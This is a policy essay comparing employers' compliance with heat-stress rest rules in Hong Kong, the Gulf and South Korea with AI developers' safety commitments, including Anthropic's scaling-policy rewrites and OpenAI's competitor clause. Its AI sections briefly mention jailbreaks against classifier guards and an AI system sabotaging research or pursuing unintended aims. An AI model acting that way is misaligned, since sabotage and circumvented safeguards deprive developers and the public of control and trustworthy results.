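An official heat warning removes most of the doubt about whether a workplace has crossed the line. Hong Kong's Labour Department has issued more than 200 warnings since May 2023, each advising employers to give outdoor workers extra rest. Unions and campaign groups have asked workers whether they got that rest.

### Rest breaks in Hong Kong

| Date | Who ran the survey | Sample | Extra rest during warnings |
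|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Greenpeace and the Hong Kong Catholic Commission for Labour Affairs | 123 construction workers and cleaners | More than 40% got none |
| June to August 2024 | Association for the Rights of Industrial Accident Victims | About 400, mainly construction workers and cleaners | Nearly half got none |
| 2024 | Hong Kong Federation of Trade Unions and the Occupational Safety and Health Association | 739 workers | No figure; half said the warnings had not improved their conditions |
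| May to July 2026 | Federation of Hong Kong and Kowloon Labour Unions | Nearly 550 cleaners | No figure; 32% said nobody had told them of warnings |
| August 2026 | Service Industry General Union | More than 500 street cleaners, security guards, gardeners and delivery riders | 37% got none |

None of these surveys gives the share of workers who got the full rest that the guidelines advise. Subtracting the workers who got no extra rest gives only an upper limit. That limit is under 60 per cent in the first survey (RTHK, 2023), little more than half in the 2024 survey (RTHK, *Labour rights group says heat protections not enough*, 2024) and 63 per cent in the latest one (RTHK, *Most outdoor workers 'unaware of heat-stress rules'*, 2026). These figures would include a worker who got five extra minutes when the guidelines advised 45.

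Full compliance may be very rare in the hardest jobs. Even under an amber warning, the lowest of the three, people doing "very heavy" work should rest for 45 minutes of each hour. Ho Ping-tak, who leads a union of bamboo scaffolders, told Hong Kong Free Press (2023) that he had not heard of any construction site following the guidelines.

The surveys cannot show whether employers have improved. If Greenpeace had picked its 123 workers at random, a result of 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, well above the three-point gap between 40 and 37. The true uncertainty is larger because unions and campaigners often find people to interview through their own contacts. The mix of jobs also changed. Sunday Examiner's *Heat-related illness affects 60 per cent of outdoor workers* (2023) puts the first sample at about 70 construction workers and 50 cleaners,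 while the last sample apparently included no construction workers.

Even reports of the same survey can differ. For August 2026, RTHK reports separately that 39 per cent had worked outdoors for more than four hours and that 37 per cent had no extra rest. The Standard's *Union says many frontline workers still lack heat protection* instead reports a single group of nearly 40 per cent who worked for more than four hours without extra rest or protective equipment.

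Some employers and workers may not know about the scheme. According to HRD's *No extra rest time for Hong Kong workers despite heat warning system*, more than 70 per cent of the workers in the 2023 survey had not been told it existed. Three years later, more than half of the service workers were still unaware of the guidelines or unclear about them. Oxfam's researchers told Chow (2024) that cleaners seldom check their phones at work, so a warning can begin and end without their noticing (*Hong Kong urged to better protect outdoor cleaners from heatstroke*).

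Other employers use the guidelines' exceptions to shorten rest. A street cleaner doing moderate work should get 15 minutes' rest an hour under an amber warning, but the employer may shorten this if it supplies cooling equipment. Samuel Wong of the Catholic labour commission says in Sunday Examiner's *Calls for review of heat protection measures amidst surging temperatures* (2026) that employers hand out small fans and immediately deduct rest time, although the fans only blow hot air in extreme heat. The head of the accident victims' association told RTHK that some employers wrongly cut into basic rest, which workers should have with or without a warning.

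The government's own cleaning department has given different workers different amounts of rest. *食環署：不會限制工友合理休息時間* (陳, 2026) reports that when journalists asked about this in August 2026, a senior official said mosquito-control staff got the 15 minutes because they could not wear fans over their protective clothing. The official also said the department followed the guidelines strictly and did not restrict reasonable rest. That may well be true, since the guidelines allow the exchange of rest for fans.

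An employer who provides a useless fan instead of a break has bent the threshold, because the response is only partial. An employer who gives no rest at all has ignored the threshold without breaching it, because the text only advises rest.

### What violation counts show in the Gulf

Qatar's midday ban is a legal duty, so inspectors can count breaches. They recorded 276 between 1 June and 20 July 2022, more than two thirds of them in construction, according to *More than 270 violations of Qatar summer working law* (Harding, 2022). A Qatari official told Harding that the number showed how firmly the government applied the ban. Nick McGeehan of FairSquare Projects, a human-rights group, said it showed that employers were not worried about breaking the law.

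The count fits both readings because it doesn't show how many sites the inspectors visited. If they made 1,000 visits and found no more than one violation on each, employers were breaking the ban at 28 per cent of the sites, but if they made 10,000, the figure was below 3 per cent. Qatar recorded 342 violations in the whole summer of 2021. The Peninsula's *Qatar Labour Ministry detects over 350 outdoor summer work ban violations* (2024) reports 368 for the whole summer of 2024. The totals may be similar because employers behaved much the same in both years, or because the ministry sent out a similar number of inspectors.

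Arab Times' *Midday Work Ban* (2025) reports that Kuwaiti inspectors visited 60 worksites in June 2025 and cited 30 companies for breaking the midday ban. If each company ran one of those sites, half the sites were breaking the ban. But the newspaper also gave readers WhatsApp numbers for reporting people working in the sun. If inspectors mostly went where someone had complained, the share of sites breaking the ban across Kuwait could be far lower.

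None of these figures concerns Qatar's limit of 32.1 °C. To record a breach of that limit, an inspector would need a heat reading from a site where people were still working. A company can also obey a midday ban while its crews work through the worst heat. Human Rights Watch (2025) cites a study that found that workers in Saudi Arabia faced the highest heat between 9 a.m. and noon, just before the ban there begins.

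Between February and May 2026, Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 migrants working in construction and bike delivery in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A mason's helper in Qatar said that workers who felt dizzy rested for five to ten minutes before the foreman called them back, and that the foreman shouted at anyone who lay down. A road builder in the Emirates found the heat hard to bear by 8 a.m. but had to carry on until 11:30.

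Neither story fits a category, because the helper had no meter to show whether the site was above 32.1 °C, and the road builder's employer may have kept to the midday ban exactly. We also can't tell from twenty people how common such treatment is among millions of migrant workers. But their accounts do show how a foreman keeps a dizzy crew working, which an inspector who arrives later may never find out.

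### South Korea in August 2026

South Korean employers must give workers a break every two hours once the apparent temperature reaches 33 °C, but the thresholds for stopping work are only advice. From 35 °C, the labour ministry recommends stopping outdoor work between 2 and 5 p.m., and from 38 °C, all outdoor work except emergency work.

On 6 August 2026, while the most severe warning was in force, journalists spent two hours among greenhouses in Pocheon. The air inside was above 38 °C. A Nepali worker weeding chives told them his employer had said to keep working, and a Malaysian worker had never heard of any rule on breaks. One farm owner said stopping for a single day would cost millions of won and asked how the government could tell farms to stop without offering support. The Korea Times' *Migrant workers in rural Korean greenhouses continue working in 39-degree heat* also reports that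 workers getting the mandatory breaks were hard to find.

If these accounts are right, the farms breached the duty to give rest, but continuing work above 38 °C only went against advice. The journalists may have seen worse farms than average, because the head of a local centre for migrant workers accompanied them.

A day earlier, with the same kind of warning in force across Seoul, the country's ten largest builders had all stopped outdoor work, according to 서 (2026), in *이례적인 폭염 탓에 개점휴업 들어선 건설현장...10대 건설사 일제히 옥외작업 '중단'*. They kept to the threshold although the law did not require them to stop. Because all ten stopped together, none fell behind the others, much as in the assurance game between two developers. But these companies also have the most money to cover a lost day and would attract the most attention if somebody died, so their stop is good evidence that competitors can all pause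 at once but weaker evidence of why they did.

Nobody knows how many smaller firms followed them. *올해 첫 '폭염중대경보'에 6330곳 작업중지 권고했지만…실제 멈췄는지는 몰라* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry advised 6,330 workplaces to stop work between 24 July and 7 August but did not establish how many did. Officials visited 903 of the workplaces and telephoned the other 5,427. In surprise inspections that summer, they found breaches of the heat rules at 24.2 per cent of building projects worth less than 5 billion won, 2.3 times the rate at larger ones.

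Other official figures look much better for employers. The daily 서울신문's *'역대급 폭염'에 안전수칙 위반 74%는 소규모 사업장* (2026) reports that inspectors found breaches at only 85 of 1,197 vulnerable workplaces that summer, about 7 per cent. But the most common faults were basic ones such as missing thermometers, records and training. 서울신문's *2시간마다 20분 휴식?* (2026) reports the same pattern in the 1,181 violations that inspectors found in 7,619 visits over the year to June. An inspector can spot a missing thermometer at any time, but has to stay for two hours to be sure that a crew missed its break.

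Workers say that work stops much less often than these figures suggest. In 2023, the national construction workers' union surveyed 3,206 people, of whom 2,424 answered a question about work at 35 °C and above. Asia Business Daily's *Record-breaking heatwave... Workers demand "Guarantee rest breaks"* reports that 1,981 of them, or 81.7 per cent, had kept working without being told to stop. If everyone who skipped the question had been told to stop, the share would still be 62 per cent.

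By August 2026, the share who had kept working at 35 °C without an instruction was about half, according to 서울신문's *폭염보다 더 무서운 ‘일당 삭감’… 건설노동자 절반 “그냥 일한다”* (2026). This could reflect progress or a different sample, but 82.2 per cent of the workers said they had not been able to ask for work to stop even under the most severe warning.

### Deadlines that don't move

A heat warning reduces the hours available for work but usually doesn't move the deadline. Hong Kong contractors often allow four days to build one floor of a tower, and a union told Hong Kong Free Press that these schedules stayed the same when warnings were issued. A crew that rests must then work faster in the time left.

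Busan's water-meter readers have the same difficulty. The city advises them to rest for ten minutes in every hour in summer, but one reader said the daily quota was still 150 to 200 meters (옥, 2026, *무더위에 여전히 열악한 노동자 휴게시설*). A reader who checks 200 meters in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, or two minutes if they take the breaks.

Working faster can cancel out much of the benefit of resting. Suppose that a worker produces 300 watts of heat at the normal pace and 115 watts at rest, and that heat production rises in step with speed. To finish the same work in 50 minutes of each hour, the worker has to go 20 per cent faster and produce 360 watts. The hourly average is then:

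(50 × 360 + 10 × 115) / 60 = 319 W

This is slightly more than the 300 watts without a break. Ten minutes in the shade with a drink still helps, but the body has to lose at least as much heat as it would without the break. An employer can therefore comply with a threshold while the fixed deadline removes much of its protection.

The penalty for finishing late can also be far greater than the cost of the rest. Roy Liu, a subcontractor who installs glass façades in Hong Kong, told Hong Kong Free Press that if 20 workers each rest for 45 minutes, he loses 15 hours of labour, or about two workers for a day. At HK$1,000 a day each, that is roughly HK$2,000 for each hour a heat warning is in force. A main contractor can fine a subcontractor several hundred thousand Hong Kong dollars for delay. Liu would easily recover the wages on a large job, but a few warnings late in a tight schedule could trigger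 the fine.

Contracts already make allowances for rain, and Ho suggests treating rest during heat warnings the same way, with a later deadline and no penalty. *폭염 뉴노멀* (박, 권 and 황, 2026) reports that the South Korean courier company CJ Logistics lets its drivers stop work in extreme heat and does not hold them responsible for late deliveries. A right to stop is more useful to drivers when it comes with a later deadline, but a company's description of its policy does not show how often drivers use it.

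### Pay by the piece or delivery

Workers paid by the basket or the parcel lose wages whenever they take a break. *Heat-related illness symptoms among migrant farmworkers*, a systematic review, links piece-rate pay to working harder, taking fewer breaks for rest and water, and having more symptoms of heat illness.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for why workers carry on in dangerous heat. Bethel and Harger (2014), in *Heat-Related Illness among Oregon Farmworkers*, interviewed 100 farmworkers in the summer of 2013. Those paid by the piece tended to know more about heat and were more likely to be very worried about it, yet less likely to feel very comfortable taking breaks. The study interviewed each person only once, so it cannot prove that the pay system caused the difference.

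*Impacts of Climate Change and Heat Stress on Farmworkers' Health* mentions an argument for piece rates, which is that workers paid this way can adjust their effort to the heat more easily. Such self-pacing seems to have protected the stadium workers in Qatar. But workers who need to earn a certain amount by evening have little freedom to slow down, even if they are allowed to set their own pace.

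Delivery riders have even less control over when work arrives. The six riders Human Rights Watch interviewed in 2026 described tight delivery times and said they feared losing income or their jobs if they refused an order. Kuwait and Qatar address part of the problem by banning bike deliveries during midday hours. These bans also keep riders who rest from losing orders to those who don't.

### Subcontracting

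On a large building project, the developer sets the completion date, the main contractor divides the work, and a subcontractor employs the crew. The subcontractor has to decide whether the crew rests and has to pay if resting causes a delay, while the people who could extend the deadline face little of the danger from the heat.

Competition adds to this pressure. Liu feared that a main contractor would blame a delay on his company's management and choose someone else next time. A subcontractor who stops for heat while others keep going can therefore lose future work as well as profit on the current job. This is the clearest example in the heat evidence of competition weakening a threshold, although it rests on one businessman's account of his incentives.

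Contract terms can hinder even inexpensive precautions. Wong says many outsourced cleaners for Hong Kong's government are not allowed to wear cooling vests because contractors fear heavy fines if a vest covers the reflective strips on the uniform. Government departments have designed their own vests but have not updated the contracts to permit them. Contractors fear the fines more than the effects of the heat, and competition plays no part in the problem.

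### Fear of dismissal

South Korean workers, like those in Qatar, have a legal right to stop work. The right applies when danger is imminent, but many workers fear they will delay the job or face retaliation from their employer, according to *폭염 뉴노멀* (이, 2026).

The threat need not be explicit. *Lived experiences of heat stress among migrant agricultural workers in Spain* describes farm workers in Almería who said they sometimes stepped outside a greenhouse to cool off, but not when a supervisor was there. One man explained that anyone who left would not get back in, because plenty of others wanted the work. Workers compete with each other as companies do, and a worker who is the only one to stop can lose out.

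A migrant whose visa or housing depends on the job risks losing much more than a day's pay. In *Using a Qualitative Phenomenological Approach to Inform the Etiology and Prevention*, an Australian study, one participant describes labour-hire workers who would have to go home if they were injured. She argues for a system that lets workers complain without being punished. Without one, a low number of complaints may mean only that workers are afraid to make them.

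### Workers who choose to finish

Some people carry on when nobody has ordered them to. According to *Hong Kong authorities should push back deadlines for construction work*, union leaders in Hong Kong told Chow that workers often skip breaks and rush to finish. *Heat Stress Prevention and Management in the Construction Industry* reports that natural-gas construction workers and managers in Texas named self-imposed pressure and their co-workers' habits among the barriers to safety.

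Workers may carry on because they need the money. Korean day labourers lose pay when they rest, as 서울신문's *폭염보다 더 무서운 ‘일당 삭감’…건설노동자 절반 “그냥 일한다”* (2026) explains, and 51.8 per cent of those surveyed had suffered dizziness in the heat. Workers may also carry on out of embarrassment. According to The Standard, a cleaner in Hong Kong told a radio programme that passers-by took resting workers for shirkers, and that their looks pushed people back to work before they had recovered.

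Such choices depend on terms that the employer or client set, though an employer could cite them as proof that the crew did not want to stop. Workers might choose differently if a break no longer reduced anyone's wages. A paid stop for the entire crew would also spare each worker from having to ask for one.

Not all of these mechanisms depend on competition. Busan's waterworks has no competitor for reading the city's meters, yet a fixed quota is enough to discourage its meter readers from stopping to rest. Competition adds to the pressure in construction, where the next contract may go to whoever finished on time. A rule that bound every builder would remove that added pressure, but crews would still have to finish a floor in four days.

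### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

So far, the capability thresholds that AI companies have treated as crossed have mostly required extra safeguards rather than a halt. In that respect they resemble rules on rest breaks, which let work continue under better conditions.

Anthropic had already switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, so it kept to its threshold on protection against misuse.

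Those protections have lasted. In the July 2026 edition of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep them at least as strong. They include classifier guards, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Anthropic also continually looks for new jailbreaks. It says it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

The record on security is less favourable, because Anthropic narrowed the matching standard eight days before the release. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees acting for a foreign state. The change extended the exclusion to every state-compromised insider and to sophisticated insiders in general.

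Anthropic considered jailbreaks a more likely route to misuse than theft, but one employee who copied the model and published it could also give many people access. Such a theft is less likely because only a few employees could carry it out, but it would still be just as harmful. For the threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic's reason was instead that the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which generally does not require anyone to steal the model.

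On security, therefore, Anthropic redefined its promise just before it had to keep it. This was an override if the old standard would have delayed Opus 4 or cost a lot to meet, but Anthropic does not discuss that in its change log. The company had nothing to avoid if it already met the old standard, but the timing would be much harder to defend if it did not.

Anthropic had once before loosened a standard already in force. In October 2024 it dropped protection against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) from the ASL-2 security standard, which then applied to its models. It reasoned that those models had not reached dangerous thresholds, so copying them would do little harm. That reason depends on the danger, not on the cost of protection, so this looks more like a justified revision.

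### OpenAI's models rated "High"

OpenAI has also erred on the side of caution in biology. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and treated it as "High" in biological capability. In the system card, a report on tests and safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of the model giving a novice meaningful help. It still applied the safeguards for that level at launch, including monitoring and training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

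On that account, OpenAI respected its threshold. But the claim that its safeguards were sufficient comes mainly from OpenAI, and its own framework made its chief executive the judge. The claim deserves caution similar to that due a building company's statement that its crew had rested.

The cybersecurity case is more contentious. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required at that level. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

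If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI carried on without a promised safeguard. Even then, "breached" would be too strong a word unless the text was plain, and the two sides dispute whether it was. The case most resembles the manager who announces in a hot June that the company's heat limit had always referred to the temperature in the shade. OpenAI kept to the threshold on its own reading, but on the critics' reading it at least bent the threshold by settling an ambiguity in favour of release when the answer mattered. A clarification published before the model was ready would have been more convincing.

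### A late report and releases to vetted users

Companies also promise to publish information, and outsiders can check whether they have done so more easily than they can check a safeguard. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but published the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

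Google did not fully keep its reporting promise, because the report came out after the public could already use the model. The word "experimental" gave Google a reason to provide less than the full response, as a portable fan did for employers in Hong Kong. The delay meant that outsiders could not read about Google's safety tests in time, but it does not show that Google skipped any.

A company that is worried about a model can also limit who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations for defensive work. That year, OpenAI introduced a programme to give vetted security professionals fuller access to its models' cybersecurity abilities.

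A developer that releases a model only to selected users loses less than it would by pausing, because it keeps some customers and learns from their use. This is like letting only acclimatised workers continue in the heat, and it protects people only if the developer chooses its users well and monitors what they do. Since October 2024, Anthropic has set different rules for limited and general release. A model open to everyone had to withstand intensive attempts to defeat its safeguards, while a model limited to sufficiently trusted users required access controls and monitoring instead.

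Anthropic said its scaling policy had not required it to restrict the Mythos release, so the restriction does not count as a threshold that held. But it does show that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes give up sales for safety when no rule requires it. The ten Korean builders did something similar when they followed advice they could lawfully have ignored.

None of these cases tests a promise to halt development, which would be far more expensive than filters, reports or a list of approved users. A lack of reported breaches also doesn't show that there were none. Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations of its policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report is substantiated and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell its board and "may" tell the public.

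## Promises that lapse when rivals carry on

A company that expects a pause to be expensive can write an exception into its promise. One such exception is a competitor clause, which relaxes or adjusts the promise according to what the company's rivals do. For example, a building company might have a rule that work stops above 32 °C unless the crew across the street is still working. If that crew carried on, the company could too, without breaking or rewriting its rule.

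A clause that let a building company drop its heat limit when rivals kept working would protect only the company's profits, because a rival crew's work doesn't affect how hot the company's own bricklayers get. In AI, one developer's model could cause a disaster that harms people everywhere, including those another developer had paused to protect. The safety gained from a pause therefore depends partly on what rivals do, so there can be a safety argument for a competitor clause as well as a commercial one.

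### The first escape clauses

Before he joined Anthropic full-time, Karnofsky proposed in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that early voluntary promises should contain "escape clauses". His sample clause would release a company if someone who was not keeping similar commitments was "close to building more capable models than ours". He argued that nobody could enforce such commitments on every developer, and that enforcing them on only some could handicap the responsible ones in a global race. He thought almost any way of reducing AI risk had this problem, except racing ahead and hoping for the best.

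Karnofsky hoped that companies would not need the clause soon. He expected a small number of developers, all of which had shown interest in if-then commitments, to build the most capable models of the next generation. But he also expected any given level of capability to become cheaper over time, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them followed the same practices, so by his reasoning the clause would become easier to trigger.

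His sample wording is loose. "Close to" lets a company act on a forecast, and the comparison is about capability, so the rival's model need not be dangerous. The wording also releases the company from its commitments entirely instead of holding it to a lower standard.

METR had suggested a stricter version in 2023. A company could continue only if it believed that other developers' progress posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

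That admission would make companies reluctant to use the clause, since few would want to tell a government that a product they are selling is an immediate catastrophic danger. This reluctance discourages casual use, but it also gives a company a reason to look for an easier way out, such as rewriting its policy. Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording relied too much on tests revealing danger clearly and on policymakers being willing to act on it.

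Anthropic's first policy had only a narrow exception for emergencies. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's justification was that it would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

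### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a competitor clause with more protections against misuse than Karnofsky's sample. It applies if another leading developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, so a rival's weak biology safeguards would not loosen OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity.

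OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for an adjustment. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause is harder to trigger than Karnofsky's because OpenAI must confirm that the rival has already acted. This requirement also limits the clause mostly to models that outsiders can examine, such as public ones, because OpenAI will usually know little about a model still in a rival's laboratory.

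Public acknowledgement lets outsiders compare the old safeguards with the new ones. But OpenAI only has to acknowledge the adjustment, whereas METR wanted a company to admit that its work was unsafe.

The condition on overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a careless rival's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 5 per cent, and each careful developer that relaxes its safeguards adds another half a percentage point. Half a point may not look meaningful next to the rival's four, but if six developers relax their safeguards for that reason, together they add three points, almost as much as the rival did.

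OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so its minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 and the rival's are at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 if it judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. If the rival then fell to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. OpenAI promises to share information that supports its claim to be more protective, but nobody outside the company has to agree that it has met any of the four conditions.

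A rival can also influence OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold. The four conditions do not apply to that judgment. Outsiders might still learn that a rival's conduct affected the decision, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise that reasoning.

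### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

In the third version of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were not ready. It kept the safeguards already in force, so the change affected how it would handle more capable models in future.

Anthropic had reason to think that its old promise would soon become hard to keep. Its higher safety levels would probably have required it to protect its models from state-backed thieves. The company cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest standard of such security "currently not possible". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He could see no way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily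 that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to achieve, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Instead, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most clearly for AI that can automate research. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is mainly to do certain work, including ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of how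 its models behave. It could complete all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for this work, and the company will grade its own progress. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not "hard commitments". It promises to try not to lower goals simply because it has failed to reach them.

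Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and acknowledge any significant danger even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because of what others are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. It must also explain what it gains by continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports, but when the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them too.

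These duties resemble METR's 2023 conditions but are weaker. METR wanted a company to exhaust the alternatives before continuing, while Anthropic has to describe the steps it took.

Williams and Freund point out that the change also reversed Anthropic's starting position. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals had none. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It is as if the building company, which used to stop unless the crew across the street was working, now worked unless that crew had stopped.

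### The competitor appendix

An appendix to the new policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its rivals. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
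| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

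A leader's promise to delay expires sooner the faster its rivals move. Suppose the nearest competitor is six months behind and Anthropic considers two months the shortest significant lead. Anthropic could then delay for four months and still have a significant lead. If the missing safeguards took a year to build, it would be free to resume with a third of the work done, unless the competitor also proved careful, in which case Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would apply.

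The appendix requires no delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. If three close competitors have excellent safeguards and a fourth has poor ones, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its rivals are careful, so it need not delay. The same is true if the fourth has good safeguards but nobody can verify them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies.

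Karnofsky defends this caution. A company that promised to pause unless it had proof of its rivals' conduct could end up pausing at great expense when nobody thought it wise. He calls the appendix a signal of intentions and expects it to do neither much good nor much harm. But he thinks that if every developer did the same, such promises could put real pressure on all of them to avoid a race to the bottom.

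In April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The July edition keeps this sentence and leaves the three situations unchanged. An outsider could not easily show that the company had failed to consider a pause, so the addition is more a statement of attitude than a commitment.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for removing the promise has two premises and a conclusion:

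1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all AI developers do.
2. If one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and responsible developers lose their ability to do safety research.
3. A promise to pause alone can therefore make the world less safe.

Few people dispute the first premise, but "all developers" includes Anthropic. Mowshowitz, writing in April 2026, called its coding tool and its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very clearly the frontier". A company in that position influences how fast its rivals think they have to move. In Gan's model of three equally careful labs, one lab slowing down alone achieved about 27 per cent of the risk reduction that all three could achieve together. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as Futurism reported, that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". The premise supports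 only the weaker claim that a lone pause does less than a joint one.

Karnofsky expects rivals to react in the opposite way from those in Gan's model. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, which would energise them and probably help them recruit staff and raise money. If so, a pause could speed up the rest of the field. He doesn't name the companies, and no leading developer has paused to test his prediction, so both the model and his forecast remain unproven.

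The second premise depends on which developer is next behind Anthropic. If that developer's safeguards are about as good as Anthropic's, a pause by Anthropic gives the lead to a similarly careful company. The least careful developer sets the pace only if it is close enough to the front to take the lead.

The length of the pause also matters. A company that stopped for six weeks would keep its researchers and existing models, and could continue most of its safety work. After three years it might have lost its staff and its influence. Anthropic's argument is strongest for long pauses, such as one to meet the security standards that Karnofsky thought could take years, but the company dropped the promise for short pauses too. It could have promised to pause for up to, say, three months whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund suggest other promises it could have made alone without giving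 up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

Whether a developer is "responsible" depends on what it does. If it keeps up with a careless rival by going without the safeguards it recommends to others, it becomes less responsible. The world gains less from having it in front the more it gives up to stay there.

The conclusion is that a lone promise *can* do harm, which is a reason to make an exception for cases where it would. The 2024 clause already made such an exception, so Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause in force until a careless rival passed a threshold or was about to. The danger of being overtaken justifies that clause, but removing the promise altogether needs a further reason. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first, even if it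 adds a great deal to the risk.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its exit, and doesn't think that would obviously have been wrong. But he believed the old requirements were already doing damage. They directed effort towards security goals that Anthropic couldn't reach and away from useful ones that it could. They also put pressure on staff to conclude that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough, because any other finding could stop the company. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic could use an exit when it added little to the risk, it would be tempted to understate how much it added.

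These are the best arguments for the rewrite, because they do not depend on competition. Readers will not know whether the new reports are more candid until Anthropic has to describe a model that it considers dangerous and wants to release.

### Acting before the situation arises

Anthropic gave up the promise because of a forecast that careless rivals could overtake it. In the February policy, it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it repeated the sentence in July.

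Announcing the change early had advantages, since announcing it just before a dangerous release would have looked much worse. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, still credits it for admitting in advance that it would not keep them. Williams and Freund were mostly critical of the rewrite at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it, particularly because they valued the new roadmap and risk reports. Losing the pause promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

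But predicting that rivals won't cooperate can make them less likely to do so. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken their commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's new reports. In the assurance game, where each developer pauses only if it thinks the other probably will, news that one has withdrawn its promise makes a joint pause less likely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have stated its conditions clearly from the start, since a promise that openly depends on others gives them a reason to join.

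Karnofsky replies that some of Anthropic's rivals are not waiting for reassurance and would use a pause to get ahead. He also says he would not want Anthropic to proceed with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked like a realistic alternative. Anthropic is left to judge whether such a pause is realistic, and its rivals will consider its decision to continue when they make the same judgment.

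### Whether a pause would move governments

A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its model is dangerous provides unusually convincing evidence that it believes this. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic could have spurred action on the collective problem. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and releases the model anyway.

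Karnofsky thinks a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". He wants Anthropic to remain near the front of the race while it argues for regulation. He compares this to offering a draw in a game, which is more persuasive from a player who is winning because nobody can dismiss it as a loser's excuse.

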